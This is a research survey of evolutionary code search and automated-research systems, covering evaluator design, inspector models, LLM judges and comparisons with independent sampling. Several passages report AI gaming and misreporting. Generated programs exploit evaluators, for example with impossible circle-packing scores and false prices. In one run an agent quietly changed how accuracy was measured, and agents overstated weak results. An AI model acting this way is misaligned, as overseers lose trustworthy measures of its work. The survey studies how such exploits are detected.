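The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two further precautions for training a model to fix software. The developers tested each fix in a separate environment, so changes the model had made to its own environment did not affect the test. They also removed later versions of the code from the project's history, because these could contain the reference solution.

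Separating an evaluator from the agent it scores doesn't fix a flaw in the scoring rule. *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolved the software around a coding agent, whose code had to work and resist attacks. The agent could not alter the tests or the scorer, but one search still reported perfect scores on all 30 tasks, compared with a combined score of 46.7 before the search. The researchers concluded that the perfect result was an artefact of their rule for accepting changes, and they now judge security on tasks that the search isn't optimising.

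Each test needs its own environment and copy of the data. Setting these up adds little time to an hour-long test, but it could take longer than a test that runs for a millisecond.

### Vesper and inspection by a second model

A second model can read a candidate's code and look for an exploit that no test anticipated. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, an evolutionary system that includes this check and uses a coding agent to generate candidates. After the evaluator has scored a candidate, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper excludes flagged candidates from the pool of parents, so their code can't spread through the archive.

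Vesper was tested on packing 26 circles of differing sizes, with two runs per setting and 40 million tokens per experiment. The inspector was always a cheaper model than the generator. In half of the settings, the generator could look up earlier attempts in a database.

| Generator | Database of earlier attempts | Best total radius with inspection | Best without inspection | Candidates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
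| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 0% |

The results without inspection leave out scores above 3. Without this rule, the best scores for the stronger generator would have been over 10 billion. Such scores are impossible, because the circles' total area cannot exceed the square's area of 1, and this limits the sum of their radii:

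(r₁ + … + r₂₆)² ≤ 26 (r₁² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 26/π

The sum is therefore at most √(26/π), or about 2.88.

Ishibashi and colleagues write that inspection improved the stronger generator's results. It kept the absurd scores out, but the best valid result was no better with inspection in either setting. Inspection and generation shared a budget, so the stronger generator produced about a quarter fewer candidates when inspection was on. The weaker generator did worse with inspection, although the inspector flagged nothing. They attribute this to the budget that inspection used, but the weaker generator produced only 3 to 9 fewer candidates, so chance may explain much of the difference.

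In this experiment, the simpler defence of rejecting totals above 2.88 would have removed the most obvious exploits with no downside. Inspection should be more useful when an exploit has a believable score, as with the scheduler that appeared to be 13% better, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude from the flags that stronger models produce more exploits, but they compared only two models and did not measure how many flagged candidates were legitimate.

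Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on false alarms. They gave two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, 453 programs that had passed all the correctness tests and beaten the standard library.

| Verdict | Programs |
|---|---|
| Flagged by both models | 6 |
| Flagged by GPT-5.5 only | 34 |
| Flagged by Claude only | 8 |
| Flagged by neither | 405 |

The researchers reviewed the six programs that both models had flagged and judged two of them legitimate. One of the other four is debatable. It multiplies a long list of numbers and stops when the running product reaches zero, filling in zeros for the rest. That gives the right answer for any finite numbers, although the speed-up depends on reaching zero early. Requiring both models to agree reduces false alarms but can miss real faults. It missed eight programs that only Claude flagged, which contained incorrect algebra whose errors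 happened to stay within the tolerance.

Zhang and colleagues considered four programs exploits, so they removed the test inputs from the prompts and asked for new programs, none of which had the same fault. This method requires someone to rewrite each task description by hand so that it still explains the input format.

Inspectors can also be influenced by others' opinions of a solution. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that models often missed an exploit if the record showed a user accepting it. Every model tested wrongly flagged the same 3.5% of the harmless records.

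The timing of the inspection affects how much testing and inspection are needed. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a model reads the code before it runs, and flagged code receives a negative reward without being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes inspecting only submissions that had passed the tests, which requires fewer inspections but means testing every submission first.

### Checking the finalists again

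A thorough check may be too slow to run on every candidate but practical for the few that could win. Exact arithmetic and proof checkers such as Lean often serve this purpose in mathematics. Oved and colleagues used a similar procedure for the transaction and Cloudcast programs. They went through each run in order, kept track of the best score that had survived the check, and re-ran a candidate only if it would beat that score. This took about six re-runs per seed run instead of 200, or about 1,440 instead of 48,000 across the 240 runs on the two problems.

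The final check has to differ from the one used in the search, because rerunning a Cloudcast program only reproduces its false price. Seven of the winning Cloudcast programs could not be rerun, so their results remain unverified.

A late check also can't recover the time a search has spent on exploits, and it could not rescue the three transaction runs in which exploits had taken over the archives. Oved and colleagues recommend recording how much of the task each candidate completes during the search, which would have made the re-runs unnecessary.

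### Can people complete the specification in advance?

If users could list every requirement before a search, they would need few of the other defences. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* provides evidence on how often they manage this. For the study, Google DeepMind researchers gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months, interviewed them and recorded how they used it. The mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments, or about 16 per person per week.

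Participants typically started with a short run on a problem, looked at the winning solutions, changed the specification and ran it again. They moved to runs of several days only once the results looked sensible. Pictures of the winning objects were often more helpful than the code, which could exceed 1,000 lines. One participant said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The wrong solution then showed which requirement was missing from the specification.

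The mathematicians had help that most users would not have. An assistant drafted the evaluator, they could try it in a test stage before the search, and the AI critic caught many, but not all, common flaws.

The study doesn't say how long a single revision took. Google DeepMind's specialists had earlier spent "many months" discovering hidden constraints and better ways to state their problems. For the computer-systems problems, Cheng and colleagues estimate that researchers spent a few hours to a few days on prompts, evaluators and other preparation, and that the automated searches took one to eight hours. The preparation can therefore take longer than the search.

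This evidence counts against the claim that experts can usually complete a specification in advance, but it doesn't show that doing so is impossible. Anyone would have agreed that a scheduler should schedule every transaction, so the difficulty was in thinking to ask. The requirements for circle packing are few enough to list in full. The study also covers only one system and gives no count of exploits. Its participants had no strict limits on computing, and users who pay for each run may put more effort into the specification before they start.

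Revising the evaluator partway through a search also requires rescoring the candidates already in the archive. Otherwise, a candidate that exploited the old version keeps its high score, and the search continues to select it as a parent.

### When a stricter check rejects valid solutions

Most of these defences will reject good candidates if they are made strict enough. One example is the tolerance for rounding errors. A graphics processor often adds numbers in a different order from the reference program, which changes the last few digits of a correct result. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the permitted error from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of the simplest tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. They attribute the drop mainly to the rejection of valid programs that add up long lists. Many of these programs were slow, so the average speed-up among the remaining ones rose from 0.90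 to 1.25, although no program had become faster. However, the looser tolerance had accepted the program that used the wrong targets.

How strict an evaluator should be sometimes depends on what the program is for. One of the two legitimate programs that both inspectors flagged was written for exactly 64 channels of data, the number in the task. Fixing the number lets the compiler produce much faster code, and the program ran 2.2 times as fast as the standard library. It would have failed tests with other sizes. Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes fixed because such specialisation is normal practice. Someone who needed a program that works for any size would have to vary the sizes in the tests.

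The memory-management search needed an exception to its new check for a similar reason. Some programs keep or discard tokens in blocks of 20, so they can't always keep exactly the permitted number. A strict count would reject these programs, including the researchers' best design, so the revised check allows them to round to whole blocks.

False alarms can outnumber real exploits even when an inspector is fairly accurate. Suppose 50 of 5,000 candidates are exploits, and the inspector catches 90% of them but also flags 3% of the legitimate candidates. It would remove 45 exploits and about 149 legitimate candidates. These false alarms could hurt the search because an inspector is more likely to flag code that looks strange, and a new idea may look strange too. Losing 3% of the legitimate candidates at random would hardly affect the search.

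Wrongly rejected candidates are also harder to notice than exploits, because exploits tend to rise to the top of the results, where people look. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore examined tasks on which every attempt had failed, to find out whether the task was hard or the tests were faulty. This can reveal a check that rejects everything, but not one that rejects only the most unusual solution.

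## Judging hypotheses and research that no program can check

A computer can run a scheduler or measure a packing of circles, but the claim that a melanoma drug also kills leukaemia cells has to be tested in a laboratory. Scientists also want hypotheses to be new and important, and there is no agreed measure of either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds that these systems can often produce research before the field has a reliable way to judge it.

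Developers mostly use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or compares candidates. They ask it which of two hypotheses is better, whether a piece of research meets a written standard, or whether an idea is interesting. Its answer is a proxy for the eventual result of an experiment or judgment of a community of scientists.

### Tournaments in Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist takes a research goal in plain English and returns a ranked list of hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system divides the work among several agents, all Gemini 2.0 models with different instructions. One agent writes hypotheses, another reviews them using web searches, a third ranks them, and a fourth tries to improve the top-ranked ones. The system adds each revision as a new hypothesis and keeps the original, so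 a bad revision can't replace a good hypothesis.

The ranking agent holds matches between pairs of hypotheses. For the leading ones, it simulates a scientific debate of several turns about their novelty, correctness and testability, then names a winner. The results feed into an Elo rating, a system devised for chess players. Each new hypothesis starts at 1200. *SciArena* (2025), which rates language models in the same way, gives the standard formula for the chance that A beats B:

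E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the current ratings. If A has 1200 and B has 1300, the exponent is 0.25, and E_A = 1 / (1 + 1.78), or 36%. After the match, A's rating becomes

R_A + K (W − E_A)

where W is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. With K = 32, A would gain 20.5 points by winning and lose 11.5 by losing.

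The order of the matches affects the ratings. If two hypotheses both start at 1200 and each beats the other once, the winner of the second match ends at 1201.5 and the loser at 1198.5, because the second win was slightly less expected than the first.

Each match only moves points from one hypothesis to the other, so the average rating stays at 1200 regardless of the hypotheses' quality. A rating of 1400 means that the judge usually prefers that hypothesis to the others in the pool, but every hypothesis in the pool, including the highest-rated one, could still be false.

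Across 203 research goals, hypotheses that Co-Scientist wrote later in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones. Gottweis and colleagues take this as a sign of self-improvement. But one agent summarises recurring criticisms from the debates and adds them to the other agents' prompts, so the later hypotheses may be better science or may only suit the judge better.

Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings against GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and choosing the top-rated answer to each question gave 78.4% accuracy. The rating is therefore some indication of correctness, at least for questions that experts have already answered.

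The check against human opinion is weaker. On 11 open problems, biomedical experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5.

### What the laboratory tests found

Several of Co-Scientist's proposals went on to laboratory tests, most of them for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

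| Proposals tested | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs, chosen partly on earlier evidence | 5 | 3 reduced the survival of leukaemia cells |
| Existing drugs with no earlier evidence for this disease | 3 | 1 did so |
| Combinations of two or three drugs | 7 | 5 showed synergy in one cell line, 3 in another, 2 in both |
| New targets for treating liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 led to a significant effect in lab-grown liver tissue |

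KIRA6 was the only success among the drugs without earlier evidence. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while the same effect in a non-cancerous line took 180 nanomolar. Two of the other three leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the non-cancerous line, requiring 870 and 1,750 nanomolar.

These findings don't show that the Elo rating predicts laboratory results. For the first row of the table, oncologists picked the five drugs from the 30 that Co-Scientist ranked highest, so the success rate also reflects their judgement. The single-drug tests didn't include low-rated candidates for comparison, so a rating no better than chance could have produced the same table.

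Microbiologists tested Co-Scientist on a problem they had solved but not yet published, which was how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They gave it the question and minimal background, and within two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. This is the best evidence that the ranking works, though it is a single case.

Li limits the claims that systems of this type can support to the conditions tested. A successful assay supports the claim that a drug candidate works in that assay, but not that it is a clinically validated therapy. Gottweis and colleagues likewise describe their cell experiments as a viability check before more costly studies.

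*CytoCoScientist* (2026) gives its tournament a more limited role, using it only to decide which hypotheses to test first. In each round, a language model compares hypotheses in pairs, and the system tests the four with the highest ratings against patient data. It records each prediction before the test and separately reports cases in which the effect goes in the opposite direction.

### From the AI Scientist to The Agentic Scientist

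Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, has tried to automate machine learning research from the idea to the finished paper. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) describes how the company's first AI Scientist, from 2024, generated an idea, ran experiments, analysed the results and wrote the manuscript. An automated reviewer then graded the manuscript. *The Little Scientist* (2026) objects that such a reviewer shares the biases of the model that did the research, so it is likely to overlook the same mistakes.

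The October 2026 successor adds checks along the way. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, split each research cycle between two agents:

1. An ideation agent reads the results so far, without running anything, and writes a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a set of rubrics. A rubric is a written requirement that the work must meet.
2. An execution agent edits the current best program, runs it and collects evidence for each rubric.
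3. The system marks the cycle complete only if one attempt passes every rubric.
4. A program that is correct and has a higher score than the current best replaces it, whether or not it passed every rubric.

After the last cycle, the system removes parts of the winning program one at a time to find out which matter. A writing agent then drafts the paper, and a separate agent compares the paper's claims with the data.

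Rubrics can include requirements that a score doesn't measure. One project studied a way to train neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. A program that used a disguised form of backpropagation would have scored well but been useless, so one rubric prohibited this.

Lange and colleagues tested parts of the system on a task with an ordinary score. The task was to improve a program that trains a small language model to solve mathematics problems. The best runs raised accuracy on unseen problems from 47.8% to as much as 68.0%. The comparisons below each used three seed runs per setting.

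| What they varied | Result |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 4 agents working in parallel | 2 matched the best score of 1 in under half the time; 4 brought no further gain |
| Shared memory removed | slower progress, but no significant difference in the final best score |
| Kimi K3 in place of Claude Opus 4.7 | similar scores at a quarter of the cost |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Claude Opus 4.7 | less improvement, because it never tuned the settings of its new methods |

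None of these comparisons removed the rubrics, so they don't show how much the rubrics contribute.

Rubrics can miss changes to how a result is measured. In two of the three Kimi runs, the agent changed how the program measured accuracy. The trained model was supposed to answer each question once, but the agent let it answer several times and took the most common answer, which raises the score without improving the training. No rubric required a fixed test procedure, and neither the rubrics nor the evaluator flagged the change. Lange and colleagues found it by reading through the runs.

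To compare finished papers, they used an automated reviewer. OpenAI's o4-mini model reviewed each paper five times, and a sixth call combined the reviews into a score from 1 to 10. Over 70 papers on five tasks, papers with better experimental results tended to get higher scores, with a correlation of 0.44 between the two rankings. On one task there was almost no correlation. The papers given to the reviewer include their experimental results, so some correlation is expected even if the reviewer can assess little else.

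Only one paper went through outside peer review. It covered the training method without backpropagation, and a development version of the system had helped produce it. The ALIFE 2026 conference accepted it as a talk after one reviewer recommended a strong accept, one a weak accept and one a weak reject. People had chosen the topic, checked the code and references, and rewritten parts of the text. Before submission, they added text equal to 17.5% of the draft and cut 10.7%. They also changed a claim that the method "significantly exceeds" its rival to say that it performs on par. The acceptance is therefore some evidence of what researchers can do with the system, but little evidence of the quality of papers it writes alone.

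An earlier version, AI Scientist-v2, had less help. Sakana AI submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company then withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

Even a fully automated paper that passed peer review would be limited evidence. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same submissions to two committees, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can also submit many papers that are cheap to generate and report only the acceptances.

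### Judging what is new or interesting

Novelty search can fill an archive with behaviour that is new but useless. OMNI, a 2023 system whose name stands for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness", uses a language model to filter out such behaviour, on the premise that a model trained on human writing has learned much of what people find interesting. In a later version, OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes new training tasks for simulated robots as code, and a model then judges whether each task differs in an interesting way from those already in the archive.

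Novelty is partly a matter of fact, so a judge can assess it well if it can search the literature. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist's reviewing agent ideas that scientists had already published. The agent rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 on average without web search and 2.38 with it. A judge that relies on memory may therefore mistake anything it hasn't read for a new idea. Even with search, Co-Scientist can miss earlier work behind a paywall because it depends on open-access literature.

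Importance is harder to judge, because no database records it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language-model reviewers concentrate on technical validity and focus less on novelty than expert reviewers do. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own topics and wrote five papers. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop, but rated their novelty low. Nobody has compared these ratings with human reviewers' decisions, so it is unclear how reliable they are.

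### Do ratings predict results?

The most direct test so far, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), used human judges. It took research ideas about language models that experts had already rated in an earlier study. Experts had written 19 of them, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The team randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying out the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

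| Average score (1–10) | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| Model ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| Model ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, the model's ideas scored significantly higher on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, though with 43 projects these differences were not statistically significant. Their scores fell significantly further on every measure. For most measures, ratings before and after were only weakly correlated. The model's ideas that were rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

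An LLM judge that perfectly imitated the first group of experts would have preferred the model's ideas, but that preference disappeared once people had carried out the research. The study is less informative about current models because it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, and newer models may propose ideas that hold up better.

Kirgis and colleagues used newer agents and let them do the research as well. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model usage. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers. One paper got 2 out of 6 and the other got 1, both clear rejections. The agents handled all the engineering, but they dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak experiments. One author described drawing a general negative conclusion from a few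 failed signals as "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions, so they may have been harsher than blind reviewers. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

The agents also had AI reviewers to consult. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. One external tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as accurate as the stricter reviewers, whose accuracy Kirgis and colleagues caution remains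 unknown.

Write-ups can also overstate results. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested presented negative results as substantive findings, although the experiments were too small to settle the question. Sakana's draft for ALIFE overstated its method's performance until people corrected it. A judge that sees only the write-up may miss this.

A judge of computational research can run calculations as well as read. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives its judge the same computing environment as the agent and tells it to recalculate suspicious numbers. Unit errors and leaks of test data into training often show up only this way. The judge can also make things up, so it must cite line numbers and exact values for its claims, which lets an ordinary test check part of its judgement.

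### Can a good enough judge replace experiment?

Optimists argue that the scientific literature probably contains the answers to many questions that scientists still plan to test, because no person can read more than a small fraction of it. On this view, a strong model can find and combine that evidence. If it does so accurately, ranking hypotheses by the model's assessments would give the same order as running the experiments, but faster.

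The bacterial DNA case suggests that the literature sometimes contains the answer, but it can't always. KIRA6 needed a concentration 175 times as high in one leukaemia cell line as in another, and the literature couldn't include that difference until someone had measured it. Scientists also seldom publish failed experiments, and Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of negative results among Co-Scientist's limitations. A judge may therefore have read about the few drugs that worked but not about the many similar ones that didn't.

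Current judges also make imperfect use of the available evidence. On GPQA, where the answers are known, Co-Scientist's reviewing agent would score a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure comes from a small model of early 2025, and today's models are surely better. But to show that one is good enough, researchers would have to compare its ratings with experimental results, including results for hypotheses it rated poorly. They would have to repeat the comparison whenever the search moved to a new kind of hypothesis, so they would still need experiments, though fewer of them.

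A judge that is accurate on ordinary hypotheses may be much less accurate on a tournament's top-ranked hypotheses, because the system has selected and rewritten them to score well with that judge. Rewriting can make a hypothesis clearer and more persuasive without making it more likely to be true. Surrogate evaluators fail in the same way, but Janus corrects its surrogates with results from the test they approximate. A tournament without experiments has no such results to correct its judge with.

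The argument is much stronger if the judge only has to choose which experiments to run. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 of 100 hypotheses, and that the judge's ratings and the true quality follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.44, the figure for Sakana's paper reviewer. The ten top-rated hypotheses would then be, on average, about 0.77 standard deviations better than ten chosen at random. A perfect judge's ten would be about 1.75 standard deviations better. So a mediocre judge can save a laboratory a lot of work, even though its rating of any single hypothesis is unreliable.

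### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that a problem is solved, but on 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the field, published a declaration questioning whether solving is the right thing to measure. Tao (2026) posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and wrote that the signatories had drafted it within about a week because they considered the matter urgent. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major open problems. Their central claim, quoted in KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026), is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of "conceptual understanding and insight".

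This reasoning resembles the account of proxies in program search. Famous problems have served as landmarks because whoever solved one had usually found a new method on the way. Solving a problem was a good proxy for understanding as long as people could rarely do one without the other. An AI company that uses solved problems as a benchmark selects for solutions, and a system that finds them by another route can weaken the link between solving and understanding. In the notation used for evaluators, S(x) would be perfect while Q(x) might be small.

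More than 7,000 people signed "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" within a week. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, grants that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects communities of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs as they have interpreted difficult human ones.

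Some mathematicians also value solving problems for its own sake. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) profiles Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist who most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so. That is a reason to care who solves a problem, but not to think that a solution brings understanding.

Nguyen's reply depends on people interpreting the results, and the work this takes varies enormously. FunSearch's record cap set came as a short program, from which the researchers worked out by hand why the set has its shape. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean. A proof checker can certify either result, but it can't measure how much a mathematician would learn from it.

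## Whether evolution with an archive beats independent sampling

Several parts of a discovery system may contribute to a record result. The generator may already be able to produce the right method, the evaluator may be fast and reliable, or the system may have made thousands of attempts. To find out what selection and the archive contribute, researchers compare evolution with searches that lack them. The simplest is *independent sampling*, which prompts the generator many times with only the task description and keeps the best program.

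Some searches have only part of what an evolutionary system has:

| Search | Builds on earlier programs | Favours high scores | Keeps a varied archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | no | no | no |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | yes | no | no |
| Greedy search, such as hill sampling | yes | yes | no |
| OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, AlphaEvolve | yes | yes | yes |

AlphaEvolve could therefore beat independent sampling even if its archive were useless, because it also builds on earlier programs and favours high scores.

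The usual argument for evolution is that, given a sound evaluator, it outscores independent sampling on the same budget. Whether this is true depends on how researchers count the budget, whether they check the winning programs, and how many times they repeat the search.

### Equal proposals or equal tokens

Papers in this field usually compare methods by number of proposals, but Oved and colleagues count tokens in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They replayed the logs of 600 seed runs, 40 for each combination of five problems and three search systems, with GPT-5 mini as the generator. A proposal from a search system used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,100 to 6,000. The prompt for an independent sample contains only the task description, whereas an evolutionary prompt also contains the parent and part of the archive, and it grows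 during the run. A budget of 40 million tokens allows about 8,000 independent samples, or about 1,200 proposals from AdaEvolve, the system that used the most tokens per proposal.

When both methods used the same number of tokens and exploits were removed, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than independent sampling's in 12 of the 15 combinations, and slightly lower in one of those 12. In the remaining three combinations, evolution's best score was 23% to 28% higher. All three used the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks for points to be placed in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

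Removing exploits changed the results more than switching from equal proposals to equal tokens did. In transaction scheduling, the audit removed an exploit and cut AdaEvolve's ratio to independent sampling from 5.06 to 1.02. Equalizing tokens could not have exposed this exploit, because AdaEvolve found it early and the ratio was 5.06 by either measure. With exploits removed, the switch to equal tokens lowered the average ratio only from 1.085 to 1.069. Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's margin is often an accounting artefact, but by their figures unequal token budgets explain only about a fifth of the average margin.

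The switch had little effect because extra samples were helping little by then. The last doubling of the number of samples improved the best score by 1.4% on Heilbronn and 3.6% on Cloudcast, the data-sending problem, and did not improve it on circle packing.

Comparing the methods at equal token counts is fair when the evaluator is fast. If each test takes hours, six times as many samples also means six times as many tests, so comparing equal numbers of proposals is fairer. Model providers usually charge less for tokens in the prompt than for tokens the model writes. Much of evolution's extra tokens are in its longer prompts, so a comparison in dollars would probably be somewhat more favorable to evolution.

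### One seed run or forty

The same logs show how much a ranking can depend on the number of runs. Let M₁ ≤ M₂ ≤ … ≤ M₄₀ be the final scores of one system's 40 seed runs, in increasing order. If one picks k of these runs at random, the expected best score is

Σ_j [C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(40, k)] × M_j

where C counts the ways to choose, and the fraction is the chance that run j is the best of those picked. With k = 1 this is the average score, and with k = 40 it is the highest. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues calculated such values for runs of 200 iterations each. In this table, Cloudcast scores are multiplied by 1,000 and Heilbronn scores by 100.

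| Problem | Search system | One seed run | Forty seed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast | EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) |
| Cloudcast | OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) |
| Cloudcast | AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |
| Heilbronn | EvoX | 2.955 (second) | 3.523 (first) |
| Heilbronn | OpenEvolve | 2.931 (third) | 3.388 (third) |
| Heilbronn | AdaEvolve | 3.039 (first) | 3.498 (second) |

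EvoX moves from last to first on Cloudcast when only the best of forty attempts counts. Its runs vary more than those of the other systems, and a system with more variable runs can produce the best single run even if its average is low.

The ranking at forty is also uncertain because each score in the last column comes from one lucky run, and another forty runs could produce a different order. EvoX's lead on Cloudcast may come partly from an exploit, since the later audit found that a program with false prices had scored highest in its runs. On Heilbronn, whose evaluator has no known flaw, EvoX leads by only 0.7%.

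The best way to divide a budget also differs between systems. On the language-model serving problem, with a budget of about 800 proposals, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Comparing systems using the same number of runs for each can therefore put one at a disadvantage.

### Searches without an archive

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling. The sequential method first generates 20 programs. It then shows the generator three random programs that ran without errors, asks for 20 more, and continues for ten generations before starting again. The prompt includes the three programs' scores, but a high score doesn't make a program more likely to appear there. Gideoni and colleagues gave the competing methods equal budgets and compared them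 with an established evolutionary system for each type of task:

| Tasks | Budget per task | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling did at least as well | Sequential sampling did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 10 competitive programming problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 10 Kaggle competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

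Independent sampling clearly did worse on the Kaggle competitions, where seeing earlier programs seems to have helped. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem, so chance may have decided some of those results. Fifty programs is also a small number for an evolutionary search, which needs time to build on early results.

How a problem was set up often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. On a problem in analysis where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482.

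Hill sampling favours high scores but keeps only one program. In each round, the generator produces 64 or 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) compared this method with making every edit to the starting program. The comparison covered three mathematical problems, with a different open model for each and three seed runs per setting. With equal numbers of model replies, hill sampling was clearly better on circle packing. Its best packing scored 2.635983 after 14 rounds of 512 edits, beating AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, the two methods did equally well.

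On the third problem, Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, Beck and colleagues also tried adding an archive of top programs, examples chosen for their differences, and 64 separate subpopulations. None significantly improved on hill sampling, and all had lower average results. But Beck and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit, since they used three runs on one problem.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, looked for such benefits using 3.1 million generated programs. They began with greedy search, which always edits the best program so far, and added the components of OpenEvolve and of TTT-Discover's search one at a time. They ran each of the resulting 30 configurations five times on each of 12 combinations of model and problem. They ran greedy search itself 30 to 100 times per combination.

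For each configuration, Gupta and colleagues estimated how often its best results would beat those of five random greedy runs on at least 7 of the 12 combinations. The top configuration edited the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one otherwise. It won 91% of these comparisons, while full OpenEvolve won 3%, the lowest figure. The top configuration's p-value was 0.023, but with 30 configurations, one or two p-values below 0.05 are expected by chance. Correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.68, so the experiment doesn't show that any configuration is better than greedy search. It also didn't include independent sampling, so it tests the archive but not the value of building on earlier programs.

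Xing, He and colleagues (2026) tested independent sampling, greedy search and OpenEvolve, which keeps an archive, in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*. They divided a fixed number of model calls between rounds and edits per round. A single round is independent sampling, and more rounds make the search greedy. On circle packing with 128 calls to Qwen3-8B, the best division scored 0.12 higher than a single round, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. With 512 calls and the same prompt, greedy search averaged 0.9985 and OpenEvolve 0.828. OpenEvolve did better when the larger Qwen3-14B had to spread 16 points so that their distances were as equal as possible, averaging 0.995 to greedy search's 0.982.

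These studies support building on earlier programs more strongly than they support keeping a varied archive. The main evidence for a varied archive comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which scored about 10 points higher on SWE-bench with its archive than when it always edited the best agent. That comparison used one run of each version.

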